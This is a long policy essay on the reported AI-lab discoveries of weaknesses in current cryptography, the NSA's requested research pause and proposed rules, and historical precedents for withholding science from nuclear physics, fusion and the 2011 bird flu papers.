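Most secure connections begin with two computers agreeing on a key, as Alice and Bob did with the numbers 5 and 23. An eavesdropper who could work out Alice's secret number from the 8 she announced could compute the key. Ordinary computers cannot practically do this when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nor can they factor the huge numbers that protect RSA. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, which give similar protection with shorter keys. But mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break all three methods.

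Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Several of the new American standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with a convenient description of the grid but hard with an awkward description of the same grid. Roughly speaking, the owner keeps the convenient description as a private key and publishes the awkward one.

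Nobody is known to have a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them when they get one. Replacing encryption is also slow. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change. The most important systems must use the new methods for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

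### From private reports to public warnings

VandeHei, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Trump administration and the AI companies had been discussing encryption in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian testing centre at NIST that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the research, and it was unclear whether all of them did.

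Reuters gave more detail on 6 December, citing two anonymous sources, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been "in a holding pattern" on this work since October. Both said Google had brought its research almost to a standstill in November, and that all three companies had paused because the NSA asked them to. OpenAI's pause has no exact date, but The Information, a technology news site, reported on 30 November that it was recent.

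On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) second-hand summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted each company to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. The reports broadly agree, but the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so they do not amount to four separate confirmations.

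The official record starts on 2 December, when the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that these operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's rules.

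Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other technology companies, including the three AI developers, endorsed the move that night. A cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that they were "fairly surprised" to see such a warning from the NSA. British officials then confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

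On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had "always existed" and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not mention a request to pause.

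The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came the next day from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On a podcast, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide how such work was done and "who sees what when". He did not say that the NSA had stopped any particular project.

The NSA responded on 8 December. It denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The denial is compatible with the reports, because an official could ask companies to stop one line of research and still believe that AI as a whole was advancing at full speed.

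### The proposed rules

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown the companies proposals for any work that continued:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

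Reuters could not determine whether the proposals were meant as formal requirements or, if they were, how the government would impose them, which agency would police them or how widely they would apply. It also could not learn how the NSA would enforce the clearance rule.

Some later accounts go beyond this evidence. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research, whereas Reuters described a request and a set of proposals. The difference matters to a professor who wants to know whether the law forbids an experiment or a company has decided not to help with it.

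The limit on commercial users is already partly in place. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This will be harder than filtering questions about nuclear weapons. The NNSA's list could separate questions about bombs from questions about power stations, but cryptographers test ciphers by trying to break them, so they may type the same requests as thieves. A company could give verified cryptographers wider access, but it would have to decide who qualifies.

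### One finding published, another withheld

On 30 November, two days before the official warning, Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattices. It had first shown the results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside experts. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient.

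Outside cryptographers were able to examine this claim. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), they judged the work interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards, and the NSA did not change the lattice methods in its guidance. Anyone alarmed by the headlines could read the papers and the experts' assessment within days.

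But Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the other weaknesses and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the outside experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret.

People tried to guess what the secret was. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised everyone to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned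 that cryptographers use the word in an unusual way.

Cryptographers call a system broken if someone finds an attack faster than its design was meant to allow. An attack on P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An imaginary machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years for that. If somebody found an attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the machine would still need about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks. A bank manager who hears that P-256 is broken cannot tell which of these cases applies, and nobody has published the number of steps the attack takes.

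The secrecy has done visible harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price after the announcement. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush an upgrade that needs planning and testing, and disable important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks that people are reading too much into the notices and that the change is a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the finding is secret.

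Withholding the method still seems right. Unlike the lattice work, the secret research concerns systems in use everywhere, and nobody can replace them in a few weeks. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Criminals could do little with a name alone. A foreign intelligence service could use one to direct its research, but it can also read the NSA's removal list as Valsorda did. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any listed method as broken and allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A clear statement of which systems to replace first would help hospitals and banks, which have less technical advice than the armed forces.

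### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause worry most about theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a mathematical method is easy to steal because it might fit in a short document. A pause is meant to prevent theft by keeping the companies from developing such a method.

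This is a good argument for stopping the most dangerous work until it can move somewhere safer, but a weaker one for a long halt. A spy who stole the unreleased model could ask it to repeat the research, so the pause would protect little unless the company also protected the weights. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models and limited who can see the findings. The case for stopping the research is weaker if those measures work, and if they fail, a thief may still get the model, which is more valuable than the findings.

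The time needed to replace encryption is a better argument for restraint. Companies can write a patch for many software flaws in weeks, but encryption is built into satellites, bank cards, factory machines and warships. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years and still do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A small hospital will take longer than these companies, which are rich and know what the weakness is.

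The new standards protect only what people send after adopting them, so even a completed replacement will not protect old messages. If a foreign service recorded an embassy's traffic in 2024, the embassy cannot re-encrypt that copy. Keeping an attack secret for another five years could protect messages already in foreign hands until many of them no longer matter, which fast migration cannot do.

Altman made a different argument, about who should decide. He considers encryption a special case because of the government's "strong interest" in it. The government does have such an interest, since it uses codes and breaks other countries' codes. But the government includes Congress, the courts, NIST and the NSA, and the request reportedly came from the NSA, the agency that gains most from reading other people's messages. Altman also runs a company that needs the government's goodwill. His agreement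 is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to cooperate than that the NSA should make the decision.

The NSA's interests are especially hard to judge. If the weaknesses have always existed, its own mathematicians may have found them first, as Soghoian suggests. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for decades, and IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis long before outsiders did. If the NSA has already found the weaknesses, a pause might protect a source of American intelligence as well as American secrets, but nobody without the right clearance can check whether it has. Under the proposed first look, the NSA could at least learn of a weakness before those who need to fix it. The equities process was written for flaws in vendors' products, so it might not cover a weakness in an elliptic curve, which has no vendor.

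### The case against

The main objection is that other countries will find the same weaknesses. Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument with approval in their joint statement, which would be odd if they had stopped the research willingly. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do what Americans could not.

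He is right about a permanent monopoly, but the NSA may want one for only a few years. Whether it could get that would depend on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

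That comparison probably overstates the loss. The 90 days refers to the general ability of AI models, and Anthropic could still improve its models in other ways during a pause in cryptography research. A rival would also need to choose the right problem and devote enough computing power to it. AISI's tests of open models on cyber tasks suggested a longer lag, of four to seven months. But even seven months is short compared with the time left before a federal deadline in 2030.

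Commey's formula for a defenders' head start gives a rough idea of what would help most. With no end date it reduces to μ / (μ + λ), where μ is now the yearly rate at which defenders replace encryption and λ the rate at which rivals find the attack. Suppose replacing vulnerable encryption takes four years on average, and a rival needs one year to find the attack:

| Average time to replace encryption | Average time for a rival to find the attack | Chance that defenders finish first |
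|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 year | 20% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 33% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 33% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

Halving the time to replace encryption therefore helps as much as doubling the time a rival needs. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, since some organisations will finish long before others. But the government can directly influence how long replacement takes, through deadlines, money and technical help. A pause at three American companies would delay rivals only to the extent that they were going to steal or copy those companies' results.

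Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, is more concerned that restricting people who look for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because defenders cannot fix weaknesses they don't know about. In this case the private reports prompted an official warning, which VandeHei says came sooner than even the companies expected. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then sped up their own move to stronger encryption. Neither the warning nor the faster move would have happened if the research had stopped a year earlier.

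A broad pause could also stop people from testing the replacements for current cryptography. Governments are urging everyone to adopt lattice methods, and Anthropic's published work slightly reduced confidence in some of them. If those methods have a serious flaw, it would be much better to learn of it in 2027 than in 2032, when banks and armies depend on them. Anthropic published its lattice papers while its own pause was reportedly in effect, so the pause either did not cover them or allowed the company to release finished work. Any rule should explicitly allow tests of the new standards.

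One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. AI companies employ people from many countries, so a clearance rule would force them to seek exemptions or give key projects only to Americans. A French mathematician who had spent a year on an attack, for example, would still remember it after leaving the project. If barred from the follow-up work, the mathematician might reasonably take a job in Paris, and the United States would have less control over the knowledge than before.

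### Two separate discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they "separately" found weaknesses, which is relevant to how long such weaknesses can stay secret. If both found the same attack within a few months, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find it too. Mathematicians at both companies are likely to start with the most important systems, and their models have learned from much of the same published work.

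But the statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness. One might have improved an attack on RSA while the other found a flaw in an elliptic curve. That would be weaker evidence that someone else will rediscover a particular result. It would also suggest that AI can find many weaknesses in old cryptography, so keeping two results secret would still leave others for a rival to find. Both possibilities favour replacing the old systems quickly, but neither gives officials a reliable estimate of how much time they have.

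The two companies are also unrepresentative of AI developers because they have some of the world's most capable unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. A laboratory with much less of either might fail for years. The NSA could ask the companies, in confidence, how much computing power and human guidance each discovery took. If a model found a weakness in a weekend with a short prompt, officials should expect rivals to find it soon after they have a comparable model. If the discovery took a large team six months, the weakness might stay secret for longer. Publishing these figures would help rivals judge whether to try, so classification seems sensible here.

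### What could turn a request into a rule

No official has publicly named a law that would let the NSA impose its proposals. Democracy Now! called the agency's authority unclear. The statute for the NSA's AI security centre provides for voluntary cooperation, and President Trump's June order on model testing states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The NSA can set requirements for national security systems, but that power does not cover research a company funds itself.

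Several existing powers could support parts of the plan:

| Power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Impose any of the three proposals | Binds only companies that agree |
| Classification | Restrict findings to cleared staff | The government must own or control them, or have had them produced for it |
| Export controls | Keep some unpublished methods from foreign staff | Generally does not cover published research |
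| Patent secrecy orders | Stop an inventor from disclosing an attack | Someone must first apply for a patent |

Contracts are the easiest way to reach the same result without a new law. If a small team at Anthropic worked under contract with the NSA, or used the agency's classified information, the government would have a much better claim to classify what the team found. Employees who started as ordinary researchers might then need clearances to continue. This could explain the warning that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work, although Reuters did not report how that would happen.

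Export controls are the most plausible power to use against a company that refused. The Commerce Department has historically handled controls on cryptography, and American rules already cover some code-breaking technology. Under such controls, a company might need a licence to share an unpublished attack with its own foreign staff. But they would not normally stop an American from doing the research or let the NSA see it first. The closest recent precedent for compulsory reporting is President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, which used a Cold War law on defence production to make AI developers report safety test results.

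Congress could pass a new statute, as Inman wanted in the late 1970s, but it would have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts allow a prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from speaking or publishing in advance, only in exceptional cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security. A company wanting to publish its own mathematics would start from a stronger position than the newspapers, which were printing leaked classified documents.

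The government would reply that a working attack on the world's encryption is more dangerous than a history of a war. It might win an order against publishing one specific method if it could show a judge that publication would cause direct, serious and immediate harm. It would struggle to defend a rule covering all significant findings. The official assessment that there is no immediate and widespread threat would not help its case.

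A first look that only gave the NSA a copy of a paper would be easier to defend in court than one that let it delay publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court promptly and prove that a film was not protected by the First Amendment. An NSA veto would probably need similar safeguards. A clearance requirement would raise a different problem because it would restrict who may do research, and courts have said much less about that than about restrictions on publication. The government can regulate dangerous laboratory work, but mathematical research is difficult to separate from thinking, writing and talking.

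Limits on commercial users are the hardest to challenge. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Anthropic may refuse for any reason to help its customers attack encryption. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a professor who sued would have to show that the NSA had pressured the company, and that the company would otherwise have helped. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Court held that people who blamed federal pressure for social media companies' decisions lacked standing, because they had not shown a close enough link between their own injuries and the officials' conduct.

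A voluntary pause can last longer than a formal rule, which a court might strike down. The companies are the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to fight an agency whose cooperation they need, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Academics lose access but may never see the request. Under the NSA's 1981 scheme for reviewing papers, authors at least knew which subjects interested the agency and could ignore its advice or appeal to a committee.

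The NSA could fix much of this without a new law. It could put each request in writing, state which research it covers and give it an end date, perhaps six months away. NIST, which sets civilian standards, should have to agree before the NSA renews a request. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking publicly for the government. A small group of outside cryptographers could start by publishing which algorithms to replace and roughly how urgent the work is, while keeping the attack secret.

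## Publishing in part and declassifying later: nuclear physics and biology

Naming the algorithms to replace while hiding the attack would mean publishing only part of a finding. Physicists tried to hold back part of their work on uranium before the Second World War, and biologists tried to do the same in 2011 with two papers on bird flu. The physicists failed at first but succeeded a year later. The biologists' attempt ended after about three months, largely because nobody had arranged a way to give the withheld part to the people who needed it.

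### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If an atom split by a neutron releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more atoms, and a lump of material can release enormous energy. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the materials he then had in mind.

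In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could be split. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related work quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real and preparing for it.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and sent their own papers to the journal Physical Review. Fermi opposed secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

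On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure they were harmless. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to help, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

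Joliot's answer was "my opinion is to publish now". The US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a single published letter. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. His team needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American news release had led them to believe that their main result was already public.

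The French team then published an estimate that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office, and a British physicist alerted his government. Publication therefore helped start official research in both countries. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, though publication also alerted Britain, an ally.

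### The journals go quiet

Szilard kept trying. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In April 1940 an American admiral told him, in effect, that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The most valuable secret of that spring was a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the number might conceivably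 have changed the course of the war. But at least one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, so the missing American paper may not have been decisive. The secrecy also hindered the Allies, because British researchers went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

In June 1940 the Physical Review printed a paper that revealed the first step towards making plutonium. Its two authors had not seen the connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing a scheme much like Szilard's. Authors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would approve harmless ones for publication and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original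 dates and a note of thanks to the authors. Within weeks the committee was reviewing all American fission research, without any law or government involvement.

The absence of published papers was itself a clue. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no new papers on fission, and the names of the field's best-known physicists no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Flerov had guessed correctly without any secret information, though Moscow did not depend on his guess because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

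### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary restraint with the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material they need. This information is secret from its creation until the government decides otherwise. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces the idea to the wartime bomb project, where all information about atomic energy was "born classified". Officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they had to decide what to release.

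Unlike the ordinary classification order, the Atomic Energy Act is not limited to information the government owns or controls. If a private citizen works out a bomb design independently, the design is apparently secret and the citizen may not publish it. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government need not show that anyone leaked the information or had ever classified it.

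The government tested this rule against The Progressive, a small political magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had used public sources and interviews. In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin weighed the government's security claims against the constitutional rule on prior restraint and ordered the magazine not to publish. Judge Robert Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

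The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public, as the court recorded in a later opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Warren refused in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. That September other newspapers published the supposed secret, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can enforce the act against someone who worked only from public material.

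A similar law covering knowledge of AI attacks would be much harder to justify. Few people need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but a hospital's engineers need to know how a stranger could make its AI assistant leak patient records. If such knowledge were classified as soon as anyone produced it, the engineers could break the law by testing their own system and telling another hospital what they had found.

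### Why governments released fusion research

Controlled fusion research aims to get useful energy by joining light atoms, the process that powers the hydrogen bomb. American, British and Soviet laboratories worked on it in secret in the early 1950s. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, visited Britain's Harwell laboratory with the Soviet leaders and gave a speech on fusion. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) describes the speech as very open and detailed.

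The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956) record American officials' debate over their response that September. The staff proposed releasing basic research while keeping the technology critical to building a fusion reactor secret. Commissioner Harold Vance said the purpose was to bring in more scientists and so improve the chance of a major discovery. He and fellow commissioner Willard Libby opposed a smaller release because it would not achieve this.

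Lewis Strauss, the chairman, asked whether an earlier release had helped. In 1945 the government had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. Libby believed that the American process had improved as a result, while Strauss thought the Russians had probably built their own process on the same information. The commission voted 3 to 1 for the release, with Strauss against, on condition that Britain agreed.

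The final announcement took almost two more years. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* reported that on 30 August 1958, before a United Nations conference in Geneva, Strauss and the British delegation's leader announced that their countries had declassified their fusion programmes. The Soviet Union released its work too. By then the governments had little to lose, since no country could yet be sure it had achieved controlled fusion, as Time's *Monster Conference* noted. Curli also cites prestige and the wish for better relations across the Iron Curtain as motives. An Italian official at Geneva observed that the Soviet delegates were open about fusion but "tight" about every other nuclear subject, probably because fusion was so far from practical use.

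Openness soon helped scientists to check one another's work. Britain had announced a breakthrough with its Zeta machine, but other scientists were sceptical, and it turned out that the results had been misread. Ten years later, in 1968, Soviet physicists reported that a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak had held electrons at more than 10 million degrees for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's rival machine had never exceeded one million degrees or held its plasma for even a millisecond, according to Chuyanov's *History of Fusion*. Western scientists doubted the Soviet claim, so the Soviet team invited them to check it. Five British scientists took their own measuring equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the temperature, as UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow* recounts. Much of the world's fusion research then moved to tokamaks. Under the old secrecy rules, Western laboratories might have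 dismissed the result as propaganda or never heard of it.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to Nature.

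The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board later called this recommendation "unprecedented" in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. Members wrote that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits, according to The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*.

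The advice was not binding, but the journals agreed to it in principle. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports their one condition, that the US government develop a mechanism for the withheld material. Health officials who monitored bird flu in Asia and Africa needed the omitted details to know which mutations to look for.

The government had no mechanism for holding the details, deciding which scientists in dozens of countries should receive them, and stopping those scientists from passing them on. The law complicated this because the research was unclassified, and export rules that exempt published work could apply to methods the authors withheld. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer paraphrased the journals' statements as "We haven't decided yet", with a request that the government explain how responsible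 scientists could get the data. The virologist Vincent Racaniello told Zimmer that a paper without its methods made no sense, because other scientists could not repeat the work.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full. The authors revised them, and Fouchier made clearer that his altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.

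The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought nobody could misuse the information in the near term, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. The six dissenters were more worried about the details of Fouchier's work.

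Dutch officials then told Fouchier that European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons required him to get an export licence before sending the revised manuscript to Science, an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. His university medical centre went to court to establish that it had not needed one. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been needed. Even an agreement in Washington on how to share the details would therefore not have been enough for Fouchier to send them from Rotterdam while Dutch officials required a licence.

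Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012. In *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a National Academies expert committee still called it "a difficult challenge" to encourage openness while limiting the spread of dangerous results.

### Controlling the experiment instead

The main problem in 2011 was that officials stepped in after the scientists had finished and written up the work. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the government launched a new policy on risky research the day before the board announced its reversal. The government also paused funding from 2014 to 2017 for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous.

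Current policy goes much further. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes germs more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the earlier policies. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or infect new species. The bird flu experiments would probably fall under the ban. An independent board must review borderline projects, within 90 days where practicable, before an agency can fund them.

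The policy restricts publication lightly by comparison. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks for them, and editors "could consider" a stricter review of risky papers. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says the policy is not meant to prevent publication of basic or applied work. But a risk plan for a borderline project can include telling journals about a paper before submission, so a grant may come with some limits on publication.

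In July the NIH said that research it had paused would stay paused until it issued detailed rules (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The pause affected forty projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that this policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks the policy will scare people away from infectious disease research in general.

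The ban does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new germs, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. A team could therefore use federal money to design a more contagious virus on a computer, and perhaps to publish the design, but not to make the virus. This restriction is sensible for preventing laboratory accidents, but it does less to stop someone else from making the virus from the published design.

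### Four choices for an AI centre

Redacting a paper works when defenders can act without the missing details, for example by keeping an AI assistant's access to web pages separate from its access to private files. The bird flu papers were bad candidates for redaction because the people watching for a pandemic needed to know which mutations to look for. Before publishing, a centre could check whether defenders can act on a redacted version by showing it to a few of them and asking what they would do with it.

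Breit's promise to print the original dates addressed scientists' fear that delaying publication could lose them the credit. An AI researcher can now get similar protection by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished paper, a short code calculated from the text. Once the paper is released, anyone can check that it matches the code, but no one can work out the text from the code alone. A delay also needs a condition for ending it. The flu researchers planned a 60-day pause that lasted a year.

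A centre that wants to share findings with a vetted group has to set the group up in advance, with a list of members, a place to keep the documents and terms that each member has signed. The NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs was easier to share than the flu methods because it went to one company. The outside cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results are a better model for findings that affect many firms. Officials should also ask who has been left out of the group, as the British were when the Americans kept the carbon result to themselves.

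The fusion decision usefully separated basic results, which need more people working on them, from critical technology. But 23 months passed between the commission's vote and the Geneva announcement, partly because two allies had to agree. If the NSA and GCHQ expect to hold joint findings on commercial models, they could agree now to publish each finding a fixed time after the manufacturer repairs the flaw, unless either agency gives a written reason for withholding it.

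A centre that uses any of these methods should also remember that Flerov inferred a secret project from a lack of publications. If ten specialists in one kind of attack join a secret project and all stop publishing, a foreign intelligence service can notice. Letting them keep publishing harmless work would hide the project better than silence would, and it would be better for their careers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

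Breit could get American fission research withheld within a few weeks because nearly all important physics papers in the country went through one journal, and because France was falling to the German army. AI researchers can post a paper, the code and a trained model online without an editor's approval. In 1940 an outsider who wanted a withheld result had to repeat a difficult measurement, and the Germans got theirs wrong. An engineer who hears that an open-weight model has a certain weakness can download the model and start looking for the weakness the same day.

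Control over materials also supports secrecy about bomb designs. A country that learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the factories to make them. Biology offers less of this protection. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama said in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that dangerous biology, unlike nuclear weapons, does not take large laboratories. It still takes some equipment and skill, but a criminal can copy and paste a working prompt with almost none.

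Training a leading model is closer to the nuclear case because it takes computing power that few organisations can afford. Secrecy about weights and training methods may therefore last longer than secrecy about attacks. Companies can also repair some AI flaws by sending out an update, whereas doctors cannot protect the world's population from a new flu that way. This is a reason to publish those flaws sooner than a biologist would publish comparable findings.

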